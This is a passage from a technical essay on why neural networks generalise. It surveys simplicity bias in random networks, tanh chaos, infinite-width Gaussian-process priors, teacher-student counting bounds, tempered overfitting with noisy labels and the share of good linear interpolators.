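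To see which functions were common, the researchers wrote each one as a string of 128 zeros and ones, its outputs for all the inputs in a fixed order. They measured the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method. The method reads through the string and stores each new pattern in a dictionary, so a repetitive string needs few entries. The two constant functions score 7 on this measure, and random strings can score up to about 180. Every function with high probability had low complexity. This is simplicity bias, and it agrees with an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide class of maps:

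$$
P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},
$$

where *K*(*f*) is the measured complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map but not on *f*.

A bias of this size is enough for good generalisation when the target is near the top of the ranking. If the true function is among the million most common, the formula gives it a prior probability *p* of at least about 10^(−8), so ln(1/*p*) is at most 18. Random interpolators, drawn afresh before each prediction, would then make at most 18 mistakes on average over the 128 labels, compared with 64 for coin flips. For a function near the bottom of the ranking, ln(1/*p*) is about 92, so the limit on mistakes is higher than the 64 from guessing.

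The bottom of the ranking is an extrapolation. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that *P*(*f*) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws cover only about the first ten. If Zipf's law holds all the way down, about four fifths of the prior mass belongs to functions with probability below 10^(−10), each of which would appear less than once, on average, in ten billion draws.

The bound also implies only that common functions are simple, so a simple function can still be rare. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five binary inputs, the function whose outputs form the string 1001 repeated eight times. It outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, so it is the negation of XOR on those inputs. Despite its simplicity, it did not appear in 100 million draws. A uniform prior would probably have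 missed it too, since there are about four billion functions of five binary inputs.

These experiments measure simplicity with a Lempel–Ziv score, whereas the theory behind the bound concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, which no algorithm can compute in general. Another commenter on the *Parsing* essay objected that the score detects only some kinds of regularity, so describing the result in terms of Kolmogorov complexity is misleading. The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Valle Pérez and colleagues partly address these concerns by showing that a function's probability also correlates with other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and how easily small changes to the input change the output.

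### Why weight scale often does not matter for ReLU networks

The perceptron's shares did not depend on *M*, and the same is true of much deeper networks if they use ReLUs and have no biases. For any positive number γ, ReLU(γ*z*) = γ ReLU(*z*). Multiplying all the weights of one layer by γ therefore multiplies that layer's output by γ, and the factor passes through every later layer unchanged:

$$
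f(W_1,\ldots,\gamma W_l,\ldots,W_L;\,x) = \gamma\, f(W_1,\ldots,W_l,\ldots,W_L;\,x).
$$

All the class scores grow by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest and every input keeps its label.

Suppose the prior draws the weights of layer *l* as *s*ₗ*V*ₗ, where *V*ₗ has a fixed distribution and *s*ₗ sets the scale. Whatever the scales are, the network labels every input exactly as the network with weights *V*₁, …, *V*_*L* does. The scales therefore change neither the probability of fitting the training set nor the distribution of test errors among the networks that fit. This is why, as Peleg and Hein point out, weight scale does not affect Guess and Check.

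The argument also applies to some changes in the shape of the prior. Only the direction of each layer's weight vector affects the labels, and that direction is uniformly random under both a Gaussian prior with independent, equal-variance weights and a uniform prior on a sphere. Each labelling therefore has exactly the same probability under both priors.

Biases of a fixed size break the invariance. If the weights shrink and the biases do not, the output depends increasingly on the biases, which are the same for every input, so the network approaches a constant function. Keeping the labels unchanged requires multiplying each layer's biases by the product of the factors applied to the weights up to and including that layer. For example, if all the weights of a three-layer network double, the biases in successive layers must be multiplied by 2, 4 and 8. A network without biases keeps the invariance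 but loses some flexibility, since it must give *x* and 2*x* the same label.

The invariance to weight scale also fails for tanh, a common nonlinear function that is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. A tanh unit is almost linear with small weights and almost a switch with large ones, so changing the scale changes the labels. If the labels are real numbers, scale matters even in a ReLU network without biases, because a network that correctly outputs 1 no longer fits if rescaling its weights doubles the output. Scale also matters in classification if fitting the data means getting the loss below a threshold.

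### Which networks stay simple

How much these exceptions matter in practice depends mostly on the nonlinear function. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random networks with two real-valued inputs and evaluated each one on a 64 × 64 grid, which gives a picture of the function it computes. They measured the function's complexity in three ways. Two break the picture down into waves or polynomials and measure how much of it comes from high frequencies or high orders. The third uses Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures correlated closely.

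Random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale in the experiment, and the complexity hardly varied between draws. The exact invariance did not apply because the biases had a fixed range, but it held approximately. Networks with smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and Swish, became slightly more complex with greater depth or larger weights, while those with tanh, sine or Gaussian-shaped units became much more complex. Width had no effect on complexity for any of these networks.

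Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalisation rescales the values in each layer to a fixed mean and variance before they reach the nonlinear function, and almost removed the effect of weight scale for every type of unit. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept networks simple at any depth. When internal values were multiplied together, as in the attention layers of language models, even ReLU networks became more complex as depth and weight scale increased. Simplicity bias therefore depends on the network's design, and many of the designs that have it are popular.

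Teney and colleagues also built a network without the bias. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies with random coefficients, so every frequency is equally prominent, and with random weights its output looks like white noise. They say that using this "unbiased learner" instead of the ordinary network in the Guess and Check experiments of Chiang and colleagues would lose the good generalisation, whereas cross-entropy can be replaced with a different loss function. They also used gradient-based training to fit the unbiased network to some of the pixels of a photograph. It reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random.

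They go further and say that random networks implement simple functions, which generalise as long as they fit. Their measurements of the bulk of the prior don't establish this, because the networks that fit a large training set come from a tiny part of the prior, which may look quite different. A simple function that fits may also be the wrong one, as happened with the perceptron and AND.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

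Larger weights and greater depth make tanh networks more complex because of how they affect pairs of similar inputs. Ben Poole and colleagues worked out the theory for very wide networks in 2016. Suppose each layer has *n* inputs, weights with variance σ_w²/*n*, and biases with variance σ_b². Dividing by *n* keeps the typical size of a layer's output the same at any width, so σ_w is the natural measure of weight scale.

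Take two inputs that are so similar that the values entering the tanh units of some layer differ only by small amounts. Each unit multiplies its difference by the slope of tanh at that point, and the next layer adds up the results with random weights. On average, the squared difference changes by the factor

$$
\chi = \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh'(z)^2\big],
$$

where *z* is the value entering a typical unit. If χ is below 1, similar inputs become more similar with every layer. This is the ordered regime. If χ is above 1, they move apart, and the network is in the chaotic regime.

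The effect compounds with depth. Over ten layers, χ = 0.8 shrinks a small squared difference to about a tenth, and χ = 1.5 multiplies it by 58. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so networks with σ_w = 1 are always ordered or at the boundary. With σ_w = 8 and modest biases, the formula gives a χ of about 4.5. The growth stops once the difference is no longer small. In a deep chaotic network, the correlation between any two different inputs settles at a fixed value below 1, which approaches zero as σ_w increases.

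ReLU networks do not have a chaotic regime of this kind. A ReLU's slope is 1 for half of the units on average and 0 for the rest, so χ is σ_w²/2. But without biases, the squared size of the signal grows by the same factor, so a small difference between two inputs does not grow relative to the signal.

In the extreme case of chaos, where depth and σ_w both go to infinity, an infinitely wide tanh network gives independent outputs for different inputs. Mingard and colleagues show in a preprint that every labelling of *m* inputs then has probability 2^(−*m*). Under this uniform prior, fitting the training data gives no information about the labels of new inputs.

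### How the chaotic regime changes the prior and the test error

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that work, uses this transition to weaken the simplicity bias without changing the architecture. The network again has seven binary inputs, but now has ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. The paper samples the weights 100 million times at each of several scales between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8.

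At σ_w = 1 the prior was nearly the same as for a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 nearly all draws gave complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average function's probability is only 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions has a probability of roughly 3 × 10^(−14), compared with about 1% for the most common function under Zipf's law.

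Such a strong preference can fail to produce simple functions because complex ones are so numerous. There are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−α*K*), the total probability of complexity *K* is

$$
P(K) \;\propto\; 2^{K} \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K} .
$$

With α = 1, the two exponentials cancel and all levels of complexity are equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found at σ_w = 1. With α = 0.9, a single function of complexity 20 is still 10^27 times as probable as a single one of complexity 120, but the network is about a thousand times as likely to compute some function of complexity 120 as some function of complexity 20.

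Under the reweighting rule, each training example halves the total probability mass of the functions that match the labels only by chance. If a weaker bias lowers the target's prior probability from 1% to 3 × 10^(−14), it takes about 38 more examples to make up the difference. That is a large share of this problem's 128 inputs, though it would be trivial for a large image collection.

The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs with a variant of SGD until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 did much worse than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. In another test, with 100 training examples, the two kinds of network found almost entirely different functions. In 10,000 samples, all the solutions from networks with σ_w = 1 had a complexity of about 70 or less, while those from networks with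 σ_w = 8 had a complexity of about 70 or more.

Mingard and colleagues found similar trends with images. They trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose as they increased either σ_w or the number of layers. On the digits, random draws from ten-layer networks were also much more complex with σ_w = 2 than with σ_w = 1. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler networks shrank.

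These networks were all trained with SGD, and changing the initial weights affects SGD directly as well as changing the prior, so the test errors alone cannot show how much of the increase in error comes from the prior. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks without modelling training. At each level of complexity, they multiplied *P*(*K*) by the average of (1 − *e*)^*n* over the five functions with the lowest error *e*, which approximates the reweighting rule. The prediction reproduced the main trends in complexity for both weight scales and several amounts of data. This supports the view that the prior accounts for much of the difference, though the prediction concerns complexity and only indirectly test error.

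### Infinitely wide networks

Counting functions is infeasible for larger networks, but one can calculate the prior over functions in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A network's output is a sum over the units in its last hidden layer. If the weights are independent and the layers are very wide, this sum has many small terms, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. In the limit, the outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, it is completely described by its kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs for each pair of inputs.

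The kernel is built up layer by layer. If φ is the nonlinear function and *K*ₗ the kernel after layer *l*, then

$$
K_{l+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(u)\,\varphi(v)\big],
$$

where *u* and *v* are Gaussian with the variances and covariance that *K*ₗ gives for *x* and *x*′. Depth sets the number of times this step is repeated, and σ_w and σ_b set what each step does. Width has dropped out, so the limit cannot show how a finite width affects generalisation.

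For a ReLU network without biases, the step has a known formula in terms of the angle between the inputs, and σ_w cancels out of the correlations. For two inputs at right angles to each other, it gives these figures:

| Hidden layers | Correlation of the two outputs | Chance that the labels differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 16% |

Deeper random ReLU networks are therefore more likely to give two inputs the same label. This agrees with an earlier theorem, cited in the preprint by Mingard and colleagues, that the bias of infinitely wide ReLU networks towards Boolean functions with mostly zeros or mostly ones grows steadily with depth. A stronger simplicity bias helps if the true labelling is similarly lopsided.

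Conditioning a Gaussian process on data is easy when the labels are real numbers and the fit must be exact. Write *K* for the matrix of covariances between training inputs, *k* for the vector of covariances between a new input and the training inputs, *k*₀ for the variance at the new input, and *y* for the training labels. The output at the new input is then Gaussian again, with

$$
\text{mean} = k^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k_0 - k^{\top} K^{-1} k .
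$$

If the new input is uncorrelated with the training inputs, as in the chaotic extreme, *k* is zero and the training data don't change the distribution of the new input's output. If it is almost perfectly correlated with one of them, its output almost certainly matches that input's label. In classification, conditioning only requires each output to have the right sign, so the conditioned distribution is no longer Gaussian and researchers have to approximate it. With a single training example, they can still calculate the answer exactly. In the ten-layer case above, a random interpolator gives the second input the same label as the first with probability 84%.

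Valle Pérez and colleagues tested how well the infinite-width limit describes networks of ordinary width. They sampled ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded how the networks labelled sets of about ten MNIST digits. The frequencies of the labellings matched those from the Gaussian process very closely. The test was limited to small sets because larger ones have too many possible labellings to count.

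They then used the limit to estimate *P*(fit) for 10,000 training images, with the original ten classes merged into two, and put it into a PAC-Bayes bound on the mean error ε of random interpolators:

$$
-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{fit})} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1} .
$$

For a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, the bound was 13.4% for MNIST, 17.5% for a similar set of clothing images and 48.5% for CIFAR-10. These bounds imply a *P*(fit) of around 10^(−620) for MNIST and around 10^(−2,880) for CIFAR-10. Coin flips would fit 10,000 labels with probability 10^(−3,010), so the CIFAR-10 bound is barely better than guessing. Networks trained with SGD had errors of 2.3%, 7.1% and 32.0% on the three datasets, the same ranking as the bounds.

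If the estimates of *P*(fit) are accurate, the MNIST bound is direct evidence that very wide random networks that fit these 10,000 digits label, on average, at least 86% of new ones correctly. But the approximation seemed to overestimate probabilities in small tests, which would make the error bounds too low. The bounds also depended on the weight scale, since these networks have biases. With σ_w = 1, the error bound for a fully connected network was higher for the digits than for the clothes, although the digits are easier.

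### When the simple function is the wrong one

A prior that favours some functions must give less probability to others. By Wolpert's no-free-lunch argument, a learner that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. Mingard and colleagues point out in their preprint that the shortfall on each of these targets can be small, because the vast majority of functions are complex and the total can be spread across them.

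Some functions that random networks rarely produce are easy to describe. The parity function, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and with two inputs it is XOR. Changing any single input flips the output, so an input always has the opposite label to its nearest neighbours. Random ReLU networks tend to give similar inputs the same label, so when nearly all of an input's neighbours are in the training set, fitting them pushes the prediction towards the wrong answer. Mingard and colleagues report that trained networks can do worse than chance on parity. They also sampled networks with four binary inputs, for which there are 65,536 possible functions. A uniform prior would produce each function about 1,500 times in 100 million draws, but some appeared far less often.

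Teney and colleagues used a related task in which the network adds up several whole numbers and decides whether the remainder after division by *M* is at most *M*/2. The smaller *M* is, the more often the label changes as the sum increases. ReLU networks trained by gradient descent learned the task for *M* = 10. For *M* = 7 and *M* = 4, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers scaled up the values entering each unit to bias the networks towards more complex functions. Others failed at every scale, so a bias towards functions as complex as the target was not enough for the networks to generalise.

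Simplicity bias can also favour the wrong function when two functions fit almost equally well. In another experiment by Teney and colleagues, each image contained a handwritten digit and a band of grey whose brightness matched the digit in 97% of the training examples, so networks could predict the label from either. The networks most biased towards simple functions relied on the brightness, and accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate level of complexity. Relying on brightness causes few errors on new images made in the same way, but more when the brightness no longer matches the digit.

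## Theorems for networks with a smaller network behind the labels

In a network of realistic size, the true labelling function has far too little prior probability to estimate by counting random draws. Buzaglo and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on this probability, the target mass *p*. They assume that a small network, the teacher, generates the labels, and that Guess and Check fits a larger network, the student. Combined with the counting bound, their result shows that a typical student generalises if the teacher is narrow enough for the amount of data.

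### Copying the teacher

The main theorem covers fully connected networks that sort inputs into two classes, with no mistakes in the labels. The teacher and the student have the same number of layers, but the student's layers are wider. Each weight takes one of *Q* values, including zero, all equally likely under the prior. The activation function must map zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do. The inputs can have any distribution.

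The proof counts student networks that compute the same function as the teacher. Consider a network with *d*₀ inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, and suppose that the teacher has *d*₁* hidden units and the student *d*₁. Give *d*₁* of the student's hidden units the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's units, and set the outgoing weights of all the others to zero. The surplus units then have no effect on the output, so their incoming weights can take any value. Each weight that must have a particular value contributes a factor of 1/*Q*, and the free weights contribute nothing. Therefore

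$$
p \;\ge\; Q^{-(d_0 d_1^{*} + d_1)} .
$$

For example, suppose a teacher has 3 hidden units and a student has 100, both with ten real-valued inputs and weights of −1, 0 or 1. The student has 1,100 weights. Copying the teacher fixes the 30 incoming and 3 outgoing weights of three student units, and sets the outgoing weights of the other 97 units to zero. The remaining 970 weights are free, so the target mass is at least 3^(−130), or about 10^(−62). If all 1,100 weights had to match, the mass would be 3^(−1100), or about 10^(−525).

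The table shows how many examples the counting bound then requires so that, for 99% of training sets, fewer than 1% of interpolators have an error above 10%. The teacher has three hidden units throughout.

| Inputs | Student width | Student's weights | Weights that must match | Examples required | Examples if all weights had to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 | 130 | 1,520 | 12,180 |
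| 10 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,030 | 11,410 | 120,940 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 400 | 4,490 | 111,050 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,300 | 14,370 | 1,109,690 |

With ten inputs, the free weights reduce the number of examples required by a factor of eight or more, but that number is still higher than the number of weights in the student. The bound therefore gives no guarantee at 10% error when this student is overparameterised. With 100 inputs, it does give one, because each additional hidden unit adds 101 weights but still requires only 11 more examples.

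These figures are somewhat higher than necessary, because the copy of the teacher can occupy any three of the student's units, in any order. A student with 100 units has 970,200 ways to place three different teacher units, which lowers the requirement by about 140 examples.

Assuming a narrow teacher is restrictive. If the teacher has three hidden units, the label depends only on three weighted sums of the inputs, so any change to the inputs that preserves those sums also preserves the label. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that the assumption is less restrictive for convolutional networks, because colour images have only three input channels. They also suggest that many real datasets vary in relatively few directions.

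### Why redundancy matters

The free weights play the same role as the filler in Hubinger's example of programs that compute a line. Buzaglo and colleagues use a similar example to show when the argument fails. Suppose each function is described by a string of bits that ends with a marker. If the prior allows no filler after the marker and gives every such string the same probability, short descriptions no longer have extra copies. The number of examples required then depends on the size of the student, not the teacher.

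Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, found the same kind of redundancy in random Boolean formulas. Its "naive algorithm" is Guess and Check applied to large binary trees. Each internal node is AND or OR with equal probability, and each leaf is a random input or its negation. If the smallest tree for the target has *L* internal nodes and there are *d* inputs, a large random tree computes the target with probability at least about (8*d*)^(−*L*). This lower bound does not depend on the size of the random tree.

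The algorithm therefore tries at most about (8*d*)^*L* trees on average before it finds one that fits. As in the counting bound, the number of examples required depends on this number only through its logarithm, *L* ln(8*d*), and so grows in proportion to the size of the smallest tree for the target.

Ignoring constant factors, Berchenko estimates that a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels would be enough for targets with around 350,000 nodes. With the constants included, the same argument guarantees 90% accuracy only for targets with up to about 12,000 nodes, which is still a large class of functions.

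### Width and depth

In deeper networks, each copy of a teacher unit must ignore all the surplus units in the layer below. The number of weights that must match therefore depends on the teacher's width multiplied by the student's. Including biases, the limit that Buzaglo and colleagues prove for *L* layers is

$$
\ln\frac{1}{p} \;\le\; \ln Q \,\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(d_l^{*}\, d_{l-1} + d_l^{*}\big),
$$

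where *d*ₗ* and *d*ₗ are the widths of layer *l* in the teacher and the student. Suppose that the teacher's layers have 10 units and the student's have 1,000. Between two hidden layers, the teacher has 100 weights and the student has a million, and about 10,000 of the student's weights must take particular values.

A small change to the architecture improves the bound considerably. Let each unit multiply the weighted sum of its inputs by one additional adjustable number, its scale, before adding the bias. Common techniques such as batch normalisation include a scale of this kind. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to zero makes its output zero, so both its incoming and its outgoing weights are free. The sum then becomes

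$$
\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(d_l^{*}\, d_{l-1}^{*} + 2\,d_l\big) .
$$

In the same example, a layer now contributes 2,100 instead of about 10,000. The bound still rises with the student's width, but only in proportion to the number of units. This makes random sampling slightly worse here than choosing the narrowest network that fits, which would need a number of examples that depends only on the teacher.

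Each layer adds a term to the sum. The theorem requires the student and teacher to have equal depth, but a deeper ReLU student can copy a shallower teacher if its extra layers use weights of 0 and 1 to pass values on unchanged. Each extra layer raises the number of examples required. However, Buzaglo and colleagues note that narrow networks need depth to represent complex functions, so a deeper architecture may allow a narrower teacher. The bound alone does not show which effect is larger.

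They also ran a small experiment with linear models in which each coefficient is a product of several weights, one per layer. The weights had a Gaussian prior, and only one coefficient of the true function was nonzero. Random interpolators with two or three layers generalised hardly any better than those with one, but those with many more layers generalised much better.

Too much depth in a narrow network can also lower the target mass. Berchenko considers ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and no biases. If all the units in one layer output zero, all later layers output zero too. A layer of *w* units that receives a given nonzero input outputs only zeros with probability 2^(−*w*). At width 3, the signal from a given nonzero input is still nonzero after 20 hidden layers in only 7% of random networks. Berchenko proves that, as depth grows at a fixed width, the probability that the network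 computes a constant function approaches one. This is a very strong simplicity bias, but it leaves little prior mass for any target that isn't constant.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar bounds for convolutional networks, with the number of channels replacing the width. They also calculate how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match the test errors of two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If each weight can take four values, the teacher could have at most about 241,000 weights for ResNet-18, which has 30% error, and about 159,000 for ResNet-50, which has 25% error.

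Teachers this large can compute complicated functions, but nobody knows whether any of them labels every image correctly, as the theorem requires. The paper acknowledges that no network had achieved zero test error even on MNIST. The calculation shows that the theorem is compatible with the success of these networks, but it doesn't explain that success.

### Continuous weights

If the weights are continuous, an exact copy of the teacher usually has probability zero. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a constant instead of replacing them with zero. They assume no training input is too close to the point where a teacher unit changes slope, or to the boundary between the teacher's two classes. Then, if a student unit's weights point in nearly the same direction as a teacher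 unit's, both units are on the same side of their change in slope for every training input.

The size of this margin replaces *Q* in the bound, and smaller margins require more examples. For Gaussian inputs, the researchers found margins close to the precision of computer arithmetic, so the bound was no better than the one for quantised weights.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) studies real-valued labels. In its experiments, the teacher has two layers and five hidden units, and Guess and Check accepts students with a training loss of at most 0.01. The theorem's upper bound on the number of examples is 22 for all three student networks.

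### When some labels are wrong

If some labels are wrong, the true function no longer fits every training set. For the variant of Guess and Check that tolerates some training errors, Buzaglo and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of training examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Under this bound, the first example in the table would need about 31,000 training examples to get within ten percentage points of the teacher's error with 95% probability.

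*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies students that fit all their training labels, including the wrong ones. The networks have binary inputs. Their weights and unit outputs are 0 or 1, and each unit has a scale of −1, 0 or 1. A teacher determines the clean labels, and noise flips a share *q* of them.

To show that such a student has a reasonable chance of fitting the data, Harel and colleagues construct one from two parts. The first part copies the teacher. The second outputs 1 for the training inputs with flipped labels and 0 for the other training inputs. Two further layers combine these outputs with XOR, which reverses the teacher's output on exactly the training inputs whose labels were flipped.

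Recording which of *n* labels are wrong takes about *nH*(*q*) bits, where

$$
H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q) .
$$

Harel and colleagues prove that the second part needs only about this many binary weights, for example about 4,700 if 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. Scales of zero switch off the surplus units, as before. When *n* is large enough for the other terms to be negligible, *P*(fit) is therefore at least about 2^(−*nH*(*q*)). The PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used then limits the mean error of random interpolators to about

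$$
1 - 2^{-H(q)} .
$$

Harel and colleagues reach the same limit by bounding how much information the student contains about its training set. This limit holds even if the noise depends on the input. If the noise is independent of the input, they show that the mean error itself approaches 2*q*(1 − *q*). All these errors are measured on new examples with the same noise as the training set, so the teacher's own error is *q*.

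| Share of labels flipped | Error with independent noise | Upper limit with any noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 20% | 32% | 39% |
| 40% | 48% | 49% |

An error of 2*q*(1 − *q*) means that the student disagrees with the teacher on a share *q* of new inputs. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the typical interpolator gets about 10% of clean new labels wrong. A rough calculation suggests why the two rates match. If the student reverses the teacher's answer on a random share *r* of all inputs, the probability that these reversals match the flipped training labels is (*r*^*q* (1 − *r*)^(1−*q*))^*n*, which is largest when *r* = *q*.

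Researchers call this tempered overfitting because fitting the noise adds error that more data does not remove, but the student still does better than guessing. Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for the smallest network that fits, so choosing it gives no advantage over random sampling once *n* is large.

The upper limit for arbitrary noise also gets worse if the weights can take more than two values. With *Q* values it becomes 1 − *Q*^(−*H*(*q*)), which is already 48% for four values and 10% noise. Harel and colleagues attribute this to their construction, which uses the additional values inefficiently.

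Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible classifier has an error of *q*, every interpolator has a test error of at least *q* and a training error of zero. No valid bound on the gap between the two can therefore fall below *q*, however much data there is. They conclude that such bounds would be vacuous for interpolators.

This rules out the classical kind of guarantee, in which the gap shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but a bound can stay above *q* and still be informative. With 10% independent noise, the theorem of Harel and colleagues gives an error of 18%, well below the 50% from guessing. Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only under an assumption about the learning problem. In these theorems, the assumption is that a small teacher exists.

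### How much data the theorems require

The theorem for noisy labels requires the number of examples to be much larger than both the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher and the square of the number of inputs. The student must have at least 16 layers, with widths above roughly *n*^(3/4). It also cannot be too wide, because the error terms grow with the number of units in the student divided by *n*.

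The student can still have far more weights than examples, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. But the two conditions on width are compatible only when *n* is very large. With a million examples, a layer must have more than about 32,000 units. If we ignore unknown constants, a single layer of this width already adds nearly 50 percentage points to the limit for arbitrary noise. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real datasets.

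Chen and El Alaoui object that this is a data-rich setting even though the student is overparameterised. A fully connected teacher with *N* units has up to roughly *N*² weights, so the required *N*⁴ examples are about the square of the number of weights. For a teacher with 100 units, that means far more than 100 million examples to learn a function with around 10,000 weights. In their own theorem for linear classifiers, the number of examples is only proportional to the number of weights.

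The objection is weaker against the theorem for clean labels, where the number of examples required grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the teacher. But that theorem also requires more examples than the teacher has weights, for any target error below 50%. In the third row of the table, the bound requires 4,490 examples, which is fewer than the student's 10,100 weights but far more than the teacher's 303. Random interpolators may generalise with less data than this, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

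## Linear classifiers: the exact share of good interpolators

For linear classifiers, researchers can calculate how a typical interpolator behaves even when there are fewer examples than weights. A linear classifier labels an input of *d* numbers +1 or −1 according to the sign of their weighted sum. As in ReLU networks without biases, the scale of the weights does not affect the labels, so the usual prior is uniform over directions of the weight vector.

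### The claim that good classifiers are abundant

In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney estimated the full distribution of test errors among linear interpolators of real images. Each training example only rules out the directions on one side of a plane, so they could sample from the remaining region without rejecting any draws, instead of using Guess and Check. For each training set, they drew 10,000 interpolators this way and tested them on 5,000 images.

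With 350 training images of handwritten zeros and ones, each with 784 pixels, nearly all interpolators had a test error below 5%. On the harder task of telling shirts from trousers, about 60% of interpolators had a test error below 5%, and nearly all had one below 8%.

In another experiment, the images first passed through a layer of *N* fixed random ReLU units, and only the weights of the last layer varied. As *N* increased, with the ratio of examples to units held constant, the test errors clustered more and more tightly around a single value. The researchers conjectured that this happens quite generally.

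They proved a version of this for a simplified case. Multiply each input by its label and rescale the result to length one. A classifier fits the example if its weight vector has a positive inner product with this labelled vector. Suppose that every pair of labelled vectors, from the training and test sets alike, has the same inner product ρ. If *n*ρ is large, the typical test error is then about

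$$
\frac{1-\rho}{n\rho} .
$$

For example, with ρ = 0.1 and 900 training examples, it is about 1%.

### A typical error close to guessing

Chen and El Alaoui reach a less favourable conclusion for two standard models of data. In the Gaussian mixture model, each class is a cloud of points with variance one in every direction. The two clouds are centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of √λ along an unknown true direction. In the logistic model, the inputs form a single cloud around the origin, and an input with coordinate *s* along the true direction has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−√λ *s*)). The signal strength λ and the ratio α = *n*/*d* stay fixed while *n* and *d* grow.

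In both models, the test error depends only on the overlap *x*, the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the true one. In the mixture model the error is Φ(−√λ *x*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At λ = 1, this error falls from 50% at an overlap of 0 to 16% at an overlap of 1.

The theorem applies when α is below a limit that depends on λ. With high probability over the training set, the share of interpolators with overlap close to *x* is then about

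$$
e^{-d\,I(x)} ,
$$

where *I*(*x*) is zero at one typical overlap *x*\* and positive everywhere else. The test errors therefore gather around a single value, as Theisen and colleagues conjectured, but that value can be close to 50%.

The earlier analysis fails here because it assumes that the inner products of labelled vectors are nearly equal. In the mixture model, these inner products average about λ/*d* and fluctuate by about 1/√*d*. With λ = 1 and *d* = 1,000, the average is 0.001 and the fluctuations are about 0.03, so almost half of the pairs have a negative inner product. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the inner products can be nearly equal only if the separation between the classes grows with the dimension. The condition that *n*ρ be large also fails, because *n*ρ stays near αλ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the formula would give a test error of about 1,000%.

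### Why a typical interpolator learns so little

A rough calculation for small α explains the high error. The component of a random direction in *d* dimensions along any given line is approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√*d*. Fitting an example requires the component along its labelled vector to be positive, and restricting the Gaussian to positive values raises its mean to √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Each example therefore shifts the random direction by an average of about 0.8/√*d* along its labelled vector.

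The labelled vector itself has an average overlap of only about √(λ/*d*) with the truth, so one nudge adds about 0.8√λ/*d* to the classifier's overlap. When α is small, the labelled vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and the nudges simply add up. After *n* examples,

$$
x^{*} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\alpha\sqrt{\lambda} \approx 0.8\,\alpha\sqrt{\lambda} .
$$

The rest of the weight vector, which makes up nearly all of its length, is as random as before.

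Now take the average of the labelled examples, each being an input multiplied by its label, and use its direction as the classifier. In the mixture model, the sum of *n* labelled examples has a component of *n*√λ along the truth and random noise of length about √(*nd*), so its overlap is

$$
\frac{n\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sqrt{n^2\lambda + nd}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\lambda}{1+\alpha\lambda}} ,
$$

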